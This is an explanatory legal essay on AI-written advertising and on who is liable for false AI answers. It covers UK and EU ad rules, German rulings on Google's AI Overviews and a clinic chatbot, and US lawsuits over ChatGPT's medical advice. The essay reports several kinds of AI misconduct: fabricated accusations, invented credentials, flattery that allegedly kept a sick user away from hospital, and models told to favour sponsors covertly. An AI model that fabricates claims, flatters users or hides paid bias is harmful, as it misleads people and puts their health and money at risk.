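Google is testing advertisements that an AI model partly writes. According to Kent Invicta Chamber's *When the Answer Is Also An Ad*, one format places a sponsored option inside a list of recommendations in AI Mode. An AI-written explanation, which Google describes as independent, appears beside the advertiser's own text, and all of it is labelled as sponsored.

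Suppose a supplement company advertises tablets containing choline, a nutrient, with the authorised claim that choline helps maintain normal liver function. Google's model then adds a claim that the tablets may reverse fatty liver. The finished advertisement breaks the rules even though the company followed them.

The ASA would probably look first to the company. Its *Disclosure of AI in Advertising* says that the ASA's rules apply however content is generated or targeted, and the law firm Lewis Silkin describes the regulator's approach as technology-neutral. Farnham and colleagues likewise expect retailers to be responsible for their advertisements in ChatGPT, while OpenAI is responsible for keeping advertisements distinct from answers. Osborne Clarke reports that the ASA has also held online pharmacies responsible for customers' posts sharing referral codes for weight-loss medicines, so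 a business can be responsible for content it did not write.

But a pharmacy can change its referral scheme, while the supplement company may never see the sentence that Google's model adds for one user. Blaming the company for that sentence alone would seem harsh, though less so if the company knew the model regularly added such sentences and kept buying the format.

Google could also be responsible. The UK's 2024 Act covers businesses that promote other traders' products, which fits a company that writes part of an advertisement and is paid to show it. An EU authority would first have to address the 2013 judgment on sponsored articles in a free German newspaper. For financial promotions, UK law exempts a business that only passes on material written entirely by someone else and has no control over its content. Google could not use that exemption for an explanation written by its own model.

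A company could also instruct its model to favour sponsors in the answer itself. It would then be very hard to deny that the company was advertising, and doing so secretly would break the disclosure rules in all three jurisdictions. OpenAI says advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models that had been told to favour sponsors and found that a short instruction from the user removed the effect in all of them, except when the sponsored products were harmful. For those products, the paper concludes that educating users does not solve the problem. Even for ordinary products, the user must suspect that the advice is biased before thinking to give the instruction.

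### What the companies allow

OpenAI has loosened its advertising rules since it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Its original announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, promised none near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April 2026 the company ended its default block on advertisements in medical, legal and financial advice. The announcement still contained the promise in August, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. A regulator could treat that promise as a misleading statement about ChatGPT itself.

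The November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* prohibits advertisements in conversations about a sensitive health condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend, and in conversations where somebody discloses serious financial hardship or unstable housing. The tenant in Leeds should therefore see none after mentioning rent arrears, but might see some after asking only which credit card to pay first. To apply the rule, OpenAI has to identify sensitive conversations. Farnham and colleagues ask whether doing so itself involves processing sensitive personal data.

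A separate set of rules decides who can advertise. OpenAI approves health and financial advertisers case by case, mostly in the United States.

| Subject | Approved US advertisers may promote | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Supplements, health insurance, medical tests, hospitals, consumer medical devices, disease awareness campaigns | Unapproved products, unsupported treatment claims, experimental therapies, high-risk procedures |
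| Money | Savings accounts, credit cards, personal loans, mortgages, investment services, financial planning | Debt settlement, credit repair, debt assistance, alternative investments such as bullion |

The approved categories include disease awareness campaigns but not prescription medicines. Drug companies often fund these campaigns to encourage people to ask about treatment. OpenAI's *Commerce policies* prohibit prescription medicines and supplements, so an approved American company can advertise a supplement that it could not sell under OpenAI's shopping rules.

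ChatGPT began showing advertisements in Britain on 11 August 2026 (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). For now, OpenAI generally excludes healthcare advertisers outside the United States, and financial ones unless it approves them. British users should therefore rarely see the advertisements that would raise the hardest questions about medicines and financial promotions.

Advertisements are already common beside Americans' shopping questions about health. SE Ranking ran about 50,000 commercial prompts through ChatGPT in July 2026, and 28.7% of those on healthcare produced an advertisement. The figure for Google's AI Mode was 2.6%, but Search Engine Journal notes that the two tests used different questions. The ChatGPT figure does not show that OpenAI broke its own rules, because a question about buying vitamins is not a conversation about a user's illness.

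*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Google places advertisements above, below and, in some countries, inside AI Overviews. These advertisements come from advertisers' existing search and shopping campaigns. Since 2021 Google has required advertisers of financial services in the UK to show that they are authorised by the FCA or exempt. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority gave Google a special status in search, which allows the authority to set rules for how Google ranks and presents results. The status covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, but not the Gemini assistant.

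Microsoft also sells advertising in Copilot's answers. Perplexity shows product cards and lets people buy through its service. Anthropic says Claude will carry no advertisements or paid product placements.

Checks on an advertisement may need to cover who sees it, as well as the advertiser and the wording. In October 2026 the ASA ruled against an affiliate marketing firm whose advertisement for betting sites appeared in searches for "self exclusion bookies". Tupikova (2026), in *ASA Upholds Complaint Over Optival Self-Exclusion Search Ad*, reports that the ASA found the advertisement irresponsibly targeted, presumably because people who search for self-exclusion are often trying to stop gambling. The case concerned ordinary search, but similar reasoning could apply to a loan advertised beside an AI assistant's answer about missed rent, and the assistant may have far more information about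 the person's difficulties than a three-word search provides.

OpenAI's advertising rules do not control which firms ChatGPT mentions in its answers. A debt settlement company cannot buy an advertisement below an answer, but its website could still be one of the answer's sources. The ban on debt assistance advertisements would presumably also exclude charities that help people for free. OpenAI also bars government bodies from advertising, even to give information about their services, so HMRC could not pay to show its free refund service to people who had just read about paid ones.

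## German courts on who answers for an AI summary

When Google's model adds a false sentence to an advertisement, the advertiser and Google might both be responsible. An ordinary AI Overview has no advertiser, so the question is whether Google or the websites it cites are responsible. German judges have had to answer this earlier than most, partly because German law lets a business seek an urgent injunction (an order to stop doing something) within weeks of finding a false statement.

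Three rulings since September 2025 concern a description of surgery, an accusation of fraud and a clinic's claims about its doctors. The claimants were doctors, publishers and a consumer association, so nobody who relied on a wrong answer received any money. But the courts' reasoning affects whether a misled patient or saver could win their own case.

### Frankfurt: a misleading sentence about surgery

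In July 2025 a group of doctors objected to an AI Overview about penis enlargement that said surgeons sever the part of the penis hidden inside the body and move it outside. Surgeons actually cut only the ligaments that hold it in place. According to PPC Land, a trade publication about online marketing, the doctors argued that the description would deter patients. The Overview named no doctor, so they could not easily sue for defamation and relied instead on section 19 of Germany's Competition Act, which forbids dominant companies from unreasonably obstructing other businesses.

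The Frankfurt regional court accepted much of this argument. It thought Overviews probably reduce visits to other websites, because people who read the summary are less inclined to click on the results below it. The judges considered it "entirely possible" that an objectively false Overview could be an unreasonable obstruction. They also drew on the advertising-law principle that health information must meet particularly strict standards of accuracy and clarity because mistakes can endanger people.

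The doctors lost on 10 September 2025. The court read the Overview as a whole and concluded that users would not think surgeons cut through erectile tissue, because a bullet point below the alarming sentence explained that surgeons loosen the ligaments. The doctors had also invoked the EU's Digital Markets Act, which stops the largest platforms from ranking their own services above competitors'. The court rejected this claim because it regarded the Overview as part of the search results, not a separate service.

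Reports differ on whether the court treated the Overview as Google's own statement. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* says the judges left the question open. PPC Land reads the judgment as rejecting Google's claim that it only displays third-party information, and quotes the judges' doubts that Google has no influence over what its AI writes. The judges could have voiced those doubts without deciding the question, since the doctors lost anyway. Nobody seems to have reported an appeal.

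For health answers, the most useful part of the ruling is that one sentence in an Overview can correct another. Google said its pancreatic cancer summary went on to distinguish between types of fatty food, which would have helped its case before the Frankfurt court. The summary that suggested the Pap test to women worried about vaginal cancer would have needed a similar correction. Competition law is still an odd way to protect patients, though. If the doctors had won, a man who put off an operation because of the Overview would have got a better summary but no compensation, because he is not an obstructed business.

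### Munich: an accusation of fraud

On 20 January 2026, somebody searched for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Google's AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious practices. It listed subscription traps, frequent name changes and unreachable customer service, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. The Overview mixed up the publisher with other companies. Its leading source, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publisher.

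The publisher and a subsidiary sent Google a formal complaint on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form, which they used. Eight days after the first complaint, a search still produced much the same accusations. On 28 May LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop making most of them or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

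To reach that result, the court had to reclassify Google from an indirect interferer to a direct one. German law lets the victim of an unlawful interference demand that the person responsible stop it, even if that person was not at fault. A direct interferer makes the unlawful statement itself, as a newspaper does when it prints its own false accusation. An indirect interferer only helps somebody else's statement reach the public. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, classified search engines as indirect interferers, so they have to act only after a specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. The judges reasoned that no search engine could check every page it lists, and that the internet would be hard to use without search engines. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* describes Google's reclassification as a step from retrieval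 to authorship.

The category makes a large practical difference. If a customer's web page falsely calls a shop fraudulent, Google can keep listing the page until the shop sends Google something that makes the violation obvious. If an Overview makes the accusation, Google has to stop making it even if only careful checking reveals that it is false. Google also has to show that a seriously damaging factual claim is true. It offered the Munich court bad customer reviews, but the court held that reviews by unknown people did not prove what they alleged.

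The court gave several reasons for treating the Overview as Google's own content. The AI had answered the question in its own words, under its own headings, and added its own advice. Above all, it had made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google could also have compared the summary with its sources without contacting anybody, which is much easier than checking whether someone else's website is accurate. People can navigate the internet with ordinary links, so the argument that society needs search engines does not protect Overviews.

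The court also worried about leaving the victim with nobody to sue. The publisher could not take action against the cited websites, because they had never accused it of anything. If Google had to respond only to obvious violations, a false claim that took some effort to disprove could stay online with no one responsible for it. The EU's protection for hosts did not help Google either because, like American immunity for online platforms, it covers only other people's content.

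Google mainly argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the Overview to a newspaper's front page. German publishers answer for a front-page headline that makes sense on its own, even if an article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The Overview was also complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that a summary would be of little use if people had to check every link behind it. The decision is compatible with the Frankfurt ruling, where the correction was in the Overview itself and not behind a link.

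Google told The Decoder that Overviews "are designed to reflect the information that exists on the web" (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026), but in this case the web did not contain the accusation. Connor (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that the ruling was not final and that Google would appeal. No result seems to have come out by early December. Because the case was an application for an interim injunction, the appeal can go no further than the Munich Higher Regional Court. The Federal Court of Justice could consider the dispute only after a full trial.

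The court wrote that it might be appropriate to require Google to check only after somebody has pointed out a possible violation. It did not have to decide this, because the publisher had complained twice. Such a duty is still useful to a company whose reputation suffers over weeks, but it would not protect a patient who takes the wrong dose the first time the answer appears, before anybody could have complained.

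### A Berlin court sees only search results

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, took nearly the opposite view. A perfume company had objected to Google's Overviews and AI Mode answers that named cheap imitations of its brands. A company uses a trade mark unlawfully only if it does so in its own commercial communication, so the court had to consider whether the text was Google's.

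The court decided that the text was not Google's own content. In its view, a reasonably attentive user understands that Google has created a new format for search results and does not expect Google to write content of its own. The court thought this would be true even if the text did not refer to its sources. It also held that Google had no decisive influence over the answer, which depended exclusively on what other people had published and how well this matched the question.

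The courts disagreed partly because the cases involved different areas of law. Mentioning a brand in a list of imitations does not suggest that Google sells perfume, whereas "Yes, this shop is known for dubious practices" is an accusation regardless of who makes it. The facts also differed, since real websites did compare the perfumes with imitations, while the main claim in the Munich Overview was fabricated. Vetrugno argues that German courts are converging on the idea that companies are responsible for what their AI systems say, and also cites a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's fabrication. The Berlin ruling, which he does not mention, makes the trend look less settled.

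The Munich court is more convincing on the technology. If an answer depended only on published pages, those pages would support it, but Agnoli and colleagues found that the cited pages often did not. It is harder to say what users believe, because the Berlin and Munich judges formed opposite views of the average user and neither judgment cites a survey.

### Hamm: a clinic's chatbot invents two specialists

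The third case involved a company's chatbot rather than a search engine. Aesthetify, which offers cosmetic treatments, ran the chatbot on its own website. On 3 April 2025 a user asked whether the company's two managing directors, who practise as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered that they were and offered an appointment. In reply to two more questions, it gave the directors specialist titles that do not exist. Both men are doctors, but neither has completed specialist training.

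The regional consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sent the clinic a warning a week later. The clinic switched the chatbot off, then instructed it to answer neutrally about specialist titles and added a filter to block the German word for "specialist". The clinic refused to sign a promise, backed by a penalty, that this would not happen again, so the association sued.

The association relied on Germany's Unfair Competition Act, which implements the EU's ban on misleading practices. The clinic replied that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody had decided to make the false claim. It also said its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's web pages and standard answers, which did not contain the claim. If so, the chatbot had misreported a reliable source, as the assistants in several studies did.

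On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm rejected these arguments. It treated the chatbot as a technical tool that the clinic used to talk to customers, not as a third party whose misconduct the clinic had merely failed to prevent. The chatbot's answers were therefore the clinic's own commercial conduct. The quick repair counted against the clinic because it proved that the clinic could control what the chatbot wrote about its doctors. The court also found the distinction between direct and indirect interferers irrelevant, since the Federal Court of Justice no longer applies it to this kind of unfair competition.

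The court added that the clinic would have lost even under the more lenient rules for indirect liability. People considering cosmetic surgery obviously want to know about a doctor's qualifications, and conduct in health care must meet particularly strict standards. The clinic should therefore have expected the question and made sure the chatbot answered it correctly before launch. This comes close to a duty to test an AI system on foreseeable questions. The court did not decide whether a company would be responsible for a false answer provoked by a user's leading question. That leaves some doubt about liability when a question contains a false premise, such as when a patient wrongly writes that a doctor has already approved a treatment.

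The clinic also argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles. The court found no basis for this and thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's. The FCA's poll of young British investors suggests that the court may have overstated people's trust, but also that knowing about AI's errors does not reliably make people check.

The court ordered the clinic to stop making the claims and to pay the association €260 for its warning letter. It also allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a law firm's case note, records that the judgment was not final in June but does not say whether the clinic had appealed. Vetrugno expects the Federal Court of Justice to address AI liability in this case. It could easily do so without settling the dispute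 between Munich and Berlin, because a clinic that advertises its own doctors is a much simpler case than a search engine summarising other people's websites.

### What a patient could take from Munich

Suppose the patient with gout, whose assistant missed the new dose limit on the label, lived in Germany and was seriously ill for two months. Section 823 of the Civil Code, the general tort rule that the Munich court used to protect the publisher's reputation, also protects life, body and health. The patient could argue that the assistant's answer was the company's own statement, just as the accusation of fraud was Google's. The argument may be stronger against ChatGPT than against Google, because ChatGPT does not place its answer above a page of ordinary results. Natali Helberger, a law professor quoted by PPC Land, also considers the Munich reasoning relevant to similar services.

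To get compensation, the patient would have to prove fault as well as show who wrote the answer. The publisher did not need to prove fault because it wanted Google to stop, but compensation under section 823 requires intention or negligence. The patient would have to show that the company should have prevented the error, for example by making its system open the official label before answering a question about a dose. The Munich court's remark that Google can compare its summaries with their sources would help the patient. The company would reply that no check catches every mistake and that nobody had told it about this one.

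The patient would also have to prove more than the publisher did, because defamation law required Google to prove that its most damaging claims were true. In an ordinary injury case, the patient has to prove what the answer was, that it was wrong and that it caused the illness.

The company could still raise the defence about checking links against someone who relied on an AI summary. The publisher had never relied on the Overview. It was harmed because other people might believe the Overview, and their failure to check was not the publisher's fault. But a patient who took the tablets without reading the leaflet could share the blame, and a German court can reduce compensation accordingly. The Munich ruling does not prevent this, because it held only that the possibility of checking does not relieve the company of responsibility for what it published.

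It is less certain whether the reasoning covers an answer that accurately repeats a bad page, as some chatbots did with bixonimania. The Munich judges gave most weight to claims that were missing from the sources. But they also held that Google had adopted complaints from customer reviews by reformulating them, which suggests that a false source would not be a complete excuse. The liver-test summaries would probably be covered too, because summarizing removed the note about adult men, even if every number came from a hospital's page.

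### Why a saver is worse off

Suppose a saver asks whether a foreign savings firm belongs to a deposit protection scheme. The assistant wrongly says it does, the firm fails and the saver loses €20,000. This answer might be the company's own content just as much as the one about gout, but section 823 does not generally protect people against purely financial loss. Under the Civil Code, giving advice also does not in itself create a duty to compensate for losses from following it, so the saver would need another basis for a claim, such as a contract or a separate wrong.

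German courts sometimes find an implied contract where an adviser with special expertise or a financial interest can see that the other person will base an important decision on the information. Courts would have to extend this rule considerably to cover a free search by an anonymous user. A ChatGPT subscriber already has a contract with OpenAI and could argue that OpenAI performed it badly, though OpenAI would dispute that it had promised financial advice.

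The Munich Overview could have caused this kind of loss. It told readers not to pay unjustified demands from a company it had just described as fraudulent. A customer who stopped paying for a genuine subscription as a result might have been charged debt collection fees. The judgment protected the publisher from the false accusation, but it gave such a customer no claim for the fees.

A saver misled by a bank's own chatbot would be in a better position. Since May 2022, German consumers have been able to claim compensation when a business intentionally or negligently misleads them into a decision they would not otherwise have made. They generally have only a year to claim. Under the Hamm court's reasoning, a chatbot's overstatement of the bank's savings rate would be part of the bank's commercial conduct, just as the false specialist titles were part of the clinic's.

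Using this rule against Google would be harder. The Berlin court held that the answers increased sales of imitation perfumes only incidentally, because Google was not paid to mention the perfumes and had no part in selling them. A court could reason the same way about an Overview that recommends a savings account. The saver's rights would then depend on whether the wrong figure appeared on the bank's website or in the Overview.

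### The newspaper and the horseradish

Under product liability, an injured patient would not have to prove negligence, but the Court of Justice's 2021 ruling in *Krone* is a serious obstacle. The case concerned an Austrian newspaper column in which a member of a religious order recommended horseradish for rheumatic pain. One reader followed the column's mistaken instructions for about three hours, until the pain from a toxic skin reaction became severe. She claimed €4,400 from the publisher.

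The court reasoned that, under the 1985 EU directive, a defect had to lie in the product itself, for example in its design or presentation. It considered the advice a service unrelated to the newspaper as a physical object. The reader would probably have had a claim if poisonous ink had burned her fingers, but for the advice she had to rely on other rules, such as those on negligence.

The court could separate the advice from the product because the columnist wrote the tip and the newspaper carried it. Software composes an assistant's answer, so a fault in how it retrieves or summarises a label is easier to describe as a fault in the product, which could help patients.

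### Software is a product, but information is not

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet. It can cover a free service if the company supplies it commercially. But its preamble states that information is not a product, so the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books.

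A company would argue that a sentence about a dose is information, like a sentence in an e-book. The patient could reply that an e-book is a finished text, while their claim is about the design of the system that produced the sentence. If the assistant never opened the label, the patient might be able to prove it from the company's records, which a court could order the company to disclose.

The directive gives this argument some support. Its preamble says that a digital service can count as part of a product, such as the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. If bad traffic data can make a navigation system defective, bad dosing data might do the same to an assistant. The comparison is imperfect because the directive covers such a service only when the manufacturer controls it, and no AI company controls the web. No court appears to have ruled on the point. The argument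 looks stronger when the software ignored or misread a good source than when it accurately repeated a false one.

The Munich ruling could create a problem for patients. In a negligence claim, they would want the court to see the AI's answer as the company's own statement. But the more the answer resembles a publisher's statement, the more a product liability claim resembles *Krone*. A patient could still pursue both, blaming the company for what the answer said in the negligence claim and for the software's design in the product liability claim.

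A warning that AI can make mistakes would give the company limited protection. According to the preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and the directive does not let companies exclude liability by contract. The patient's carelessness can still reduce the compensation.

The old directive still governs products already on the market by December 2026, including AI Overviews and ChatGPT. But the new one treats software as newly supplied when an update substantially modifies it. AI companies replace their models so often that the new rules should soon cover most assistants, although a company might dispute whether an update was substantial.

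Even a broad reading of "product" would not help the saver, because the directive allows claims only for certain kinds of harm.

| Loss after a wrong answer | Can the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Physical injury | Yes |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Earnings lost because of an injury | Yes |
| Damage to private property | Yes |
| Destroyed or corrupted private data | Yes |
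| Savings lost on a bad investment | No |
| Fees or interest from bad debt advice | No |

If the patient with gout was self-employed and lost €5,000 of income during the two months of illness, the patient could recover that money because the loss resulted from an injury. Someone who lost €5,000 by following the same assistant's investment advice would recover nothing under the directive. A debtor whose eviction led to a diagnosed depressive illness might have a claim for the illness, but would face a long dispute over its cause.

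The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, including claims for financial loss in countries whose law allows them. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so savers must rely on national rules. In Germany, they usually need to show that there was a contract or a misleading practice.

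## American lawsuits over AI medical advice and false credentials

None of the claimants in the German cases had relied on a wrong answer. In the United States, several patients and bereaved families have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's answers about health, and state governments and the Federal Trade Commission have started to act too. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided whether an AI company must pay for harmful medical advice. Nearly all public information about the private cases comes from the complaints, which give the claimants' version of events before any court has tested the evidence.

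### Scott Winters and the recliner

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor who lives in Florida, began using ChatGPT in June 2024, after two years of medical appointments about bowel and prostate problems. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), ChatGPT at first gave him general information and told him to consult a doctor, but by March 2025 it was giving him a daily schedule of supplement doses. The complaint alleges that reminders to see a doctor became rarer the more he used ChatGPT.

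In June 2025 Winters had several attacks of dizziness, one while preaching. Paramedics examined him and thought his condition was stable. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, attributed the attacks to dysautonomia, a fault in the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to recover in his recliner. When he wrote that people at church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". It later suggested that his condition would not count as serious until he had eight to ten more attacks. On 13 July an ambulance took him to hospital with large blood clots in both lungs. His doctors thought weeks of immobility had probably caused the clots, and doubted that he had ever had dysautonomia.

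Winters makes eight claims. In four of them he argues, in different ways, that ChatGPT was badly designed and that OpenAI failed to warn users about its dangers. A fifth relies on California's laws against practising medicine without a licence, and a sixth on the state's ban on unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. He is also suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly cutting GPT-4o's safety testing to a few days. The last claim, that ChatGPT invaded his privacy by manipulating his thoughts, looks the hardest to win, because he chose to share the information and nobody else learned it. He wants damages, a court order making ChatGPT refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment, and the suspension of OpenAI's health products until independent auditors find them safe.

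Winters filed the suit in San Francisco on 22 July 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). OpenAI replied that people should not treat ChatGPT as a doctor or rely on it in place of medical care, in a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026). No court seems to have ruled since on whether the claims can go ahead.

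His lawyers appear to have taken parts of the complaint from earlier suits over suicides. It seeks damages under laws for the estates and relatives of the dead, although Winters is alive. It also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged "delusional and conspiratorial convictions", which does not fit his story. He can correct these passages, but they give OpenAI some easy early objections. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes similar product liability arguments in a Los Angeles case over the suicide of a 23-year-old ChatGPT user.

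The complaint blames ChatGPT's flattery, its memory of earlier chats and its tendency to offer more help. It does not allege that ChatGPT searched the web for any of these answers. The case could still set important precedents for search-grounded assistants, since most of the legal questions are the same, but it is poor evidence about how retrieved pages cause harm.

### Three more suits against OpenAI

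David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington State, is suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's advice on his mental health treatment. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reported in October 2026 that he went into hospital last year, soon after he began consulting ChatGPT. He alleges that it helped him choose medicines, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor. He says this broke California law on who may give medical advice. OpenAI will probably reply, as it did to Winters, that ChatGPT does not replace a doctor. It may add that Rosenthal was already unwell and that his doctor had advised otherwise. No court appears to have ruled on his claims.

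Later that month, the parents of Bowen Wan, a Chinese woman with epilepsy who lived in Seattle, sued OpenAI and Altman over her death earlier that year. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), she went from 400 mg of lamotrigine a day to none.

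Lamotrigine's official label warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and generally recommends reducing the dose over at least two weeks. An assistant that read the label could therefore write a gradual schedule and cite a good source for it without addressing the more important question of whether she should stop at all. In the study of patients' mistaken assumptions, GPT-5 similarly often warned about a plan and then explained how to carry it out.

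In May 2026 a Texas couple sued OpenAI over the death of their 19-year-old son, Sam Nelson, from an accidental overdose a year earlier. According to CBS News, they allege that ChatGPT told him he could safely take kratom, a plant-based drug sold as a supplement, with Xanax, an anti-anxiety medicine. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that the conversations took place on an earlier version that is no longer available (*OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*), but withdrawing a model is no defence to an injury it has already caused.

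Web search does not seem to feature in the allegations in any of these three cases.

### Whether OpenAI owed its users a duty of care

California starts from the rule that everyone must take reasonable care not to injure others, and its courts make exceptions only for strong policy reasons. OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that it did not foresee medical questions. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* highlights the complaint's use of GPT-4o's system card, a safety document that OpenAI published before Winters was injured. The card listed emotional overreliance and health uses among the subjects that needed more research. The complaint also cites OpenAI's figure of 230 million people asking about health each week, but OpenAI published that figure after the injury, so it is weaker evidence of what the company knew at the time.

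OpenAI will probably ask for an exception, citing the mushroom encyclopedia case. That decision came from a federal appeals court, whose view of state law does not bind California state judges. The decision about the shortened pharmacy leaflet came from a California appeals court, which San Francisco's trial judges generally have to follow. Winters therefore has good reason to focus on ChatGPT's design, as he does, and not only on what it wrote.

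A federal judge in Florida took a similar approach in May 2025. A mother had sued Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Judge Anne Conway held that the app could count as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle the case in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

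If ChatGPT is a product, California law gives claimants an unusual advantage. Once they show that its design caused their injury, OpenAI may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Winters argues that ChatGPT already refuses to reproduce song lyrics, so OpenAI could also have made it end a dangerous medical conversation. OpenAI could answer that lyrics are much easier to recognise than a misdiagnosis, and that many people get useful health information from ChatGPT. OpenAI would have a strong case against banning all questions about diagnosis, because a ban could also stop ChatGPT from recognising an emergency. It would have more difficulty justifying a design that kept a dizzy man in his recliner without asking about signs of a clot.

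### What caused the injury

Winters kept his conversations, which gives him evidence the man with bromide poisoning didn't have. Winters's occupational therapists also recorded that he had relied on inaccurate information from ChatGPT. Under California law, he still has to show that the advice was a substantial factor in his illness.

In their notes, Winters's doctors blamed immobility for the large clots, which helps his case. But they also thought that smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness, so his illness may have begun before ChatGPT recommended the recliner. Winters could reply that the advice still made him less mobile and kept him away from a scan that would probably have found the clots. Hours before he collapsed, he reported tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT answered that it was "not something dangerous". Clots often travel to the lungs from veins in the legs or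 pelvis, so the tenderness was an obvious warning sign in a man who had barely moved for weeks.

Other people also influenced what he did. The paramedics had told him he was stable, his church urged him to go to hospital, and his wife is a registered nurse. OpenAI would argue that he ignored better advice, while Winters says that ChatGPT persuaded him to distrust it. A jury could accept both arguments. California reduces damages by the claimant's share of the fault, even if that share is more than half, so if the jury put his losses at $1 million and his share at 40%, he would receive $600,000.

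The Wan and Nelson families may face a harder argument from OpenAI, which could claim that Wan had already decided to stop her medicine and that Nelson would have taken the drugs anyway. The chat records should show whether ChatGPT supplied the idea or only the details. But details alone can cause a death if the person would otherwise have taken less or asked a pharmacist.

### What the terms of use can exclude

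Under OpenAI's terms, users should not rely on ChatGPT as a substitute for professional advice, and the company's liability is limited to $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Winters took out a paid subscription in June 2025, so at $20 a month he had paid at most $40 before the embolism, and his recovery would be capped at $100 if the limit applied.

It probably does not apply to most of his claims. California courts generally do not let manufacturers use contracts to escape strict liability for injuring consumers. A state law also invalidates terms that excuse fraud or deliberate injury. In 1963 the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a hospital's waiver of liability for negligence because patients had little choice but to sign. OpenAI would say that nobody has to use ChatGPT, so the comparison with a hospital is imperfect.

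The terms could have more effect on where the case is heard. They require private arbitration for most disputes with American users and bar class actions. An arbitrator could award Winters damages, but the decision would set no precedent. Parents who sue for their own loss after a child's death can argue that they never accepted the terms.

The terms also matter as a warning. According to the complaint, OpenAI changed its policies in October 2025 to forbid users from getting personalised medical advice without a licensed professional. Winters had fallen ill three months earlier. He saw a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. A jury might give that warning little weight if, as he alleges, the answers contained fewer and fewer cautions.

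### Can software practise medicine?

California makes it a crime to diagnose or treat an illness without a licence. The law applies to a "person", which can include a company but not a chatbot. Winters therefore argues that OpenAI practised medicine through ChatGPT. California does not license ordinary companies as doctors, so OpenAI could not have obtained a licence.

Some of ChatGPT's answers look very much like medical practice. It interpreted one man's blood pressure readings and told him when to take a sedating antihistamine. A medical textbook could contain the same facts, but it would not apply them to his readings. ChatGPT also approved combining two antidepressants, Lexapro and nortriptyline, with little warning about side effects. The labels of both drugs caution against combining such medicines carelessly, so searching the web might have helped here.

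The closest precedent concerns legal advice. In 2007 a federal appeals court ruled on a website that helped Californians file for bankruptcy. Customers entered facts about their finances, and the software chose which property they could protect from creditors and filled in the forms. The court held that the seller had practised law without a licence, although no human had advised the customer. But the site was built only for bankruptcy filings and promoted its legal expertise. OpenAI would point out that ChatGPT is a general tool and that the company says ChatGPT is not a doctor.

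Even if OpenAI broke the licensing law, Winters would have to show that the breach caused his injury. He relies on negligence per se, a doctrine that presumes carelessness when someone violates a safety law. In 1926 New York's highest court rejected similar reasoning in a case against an unlicensed chiropractor, because lacking a licence does not by itself make a treatment harmful. The state later changed that rule. California's doctrine also requires the violation to have caused the injury, so Winters would still face the medical dispute about his clots. The alleged breach may be more useful for his claim about unlawful business practices, which lets private claimants rely on violations of other laws. That claim can lead to an injunction and the return of money he paid OpenAI, but not to compensation for his illness.

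### Free speech

American courts protect publishers strongly, and OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's answers deserve the same protection. Judge Conway considered this argument in the Character.AI case and wrote that she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that she let most of the family's claims proceed, but it slightly overstates her ruling by saying that she rejected the argument. Another judge could disagree with her, particularly because the Constitution also protects people's right to receive information.

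An injured patient may not need to win that debate. Medical advice is speech, but patients can still sue doctors for malpractice over it. In 2018 the US Supreme Court confirmed that states can regulate professional conduct even if this incidentally affects speech. It also refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with weaker protection, so a state can't control everything a professional says.

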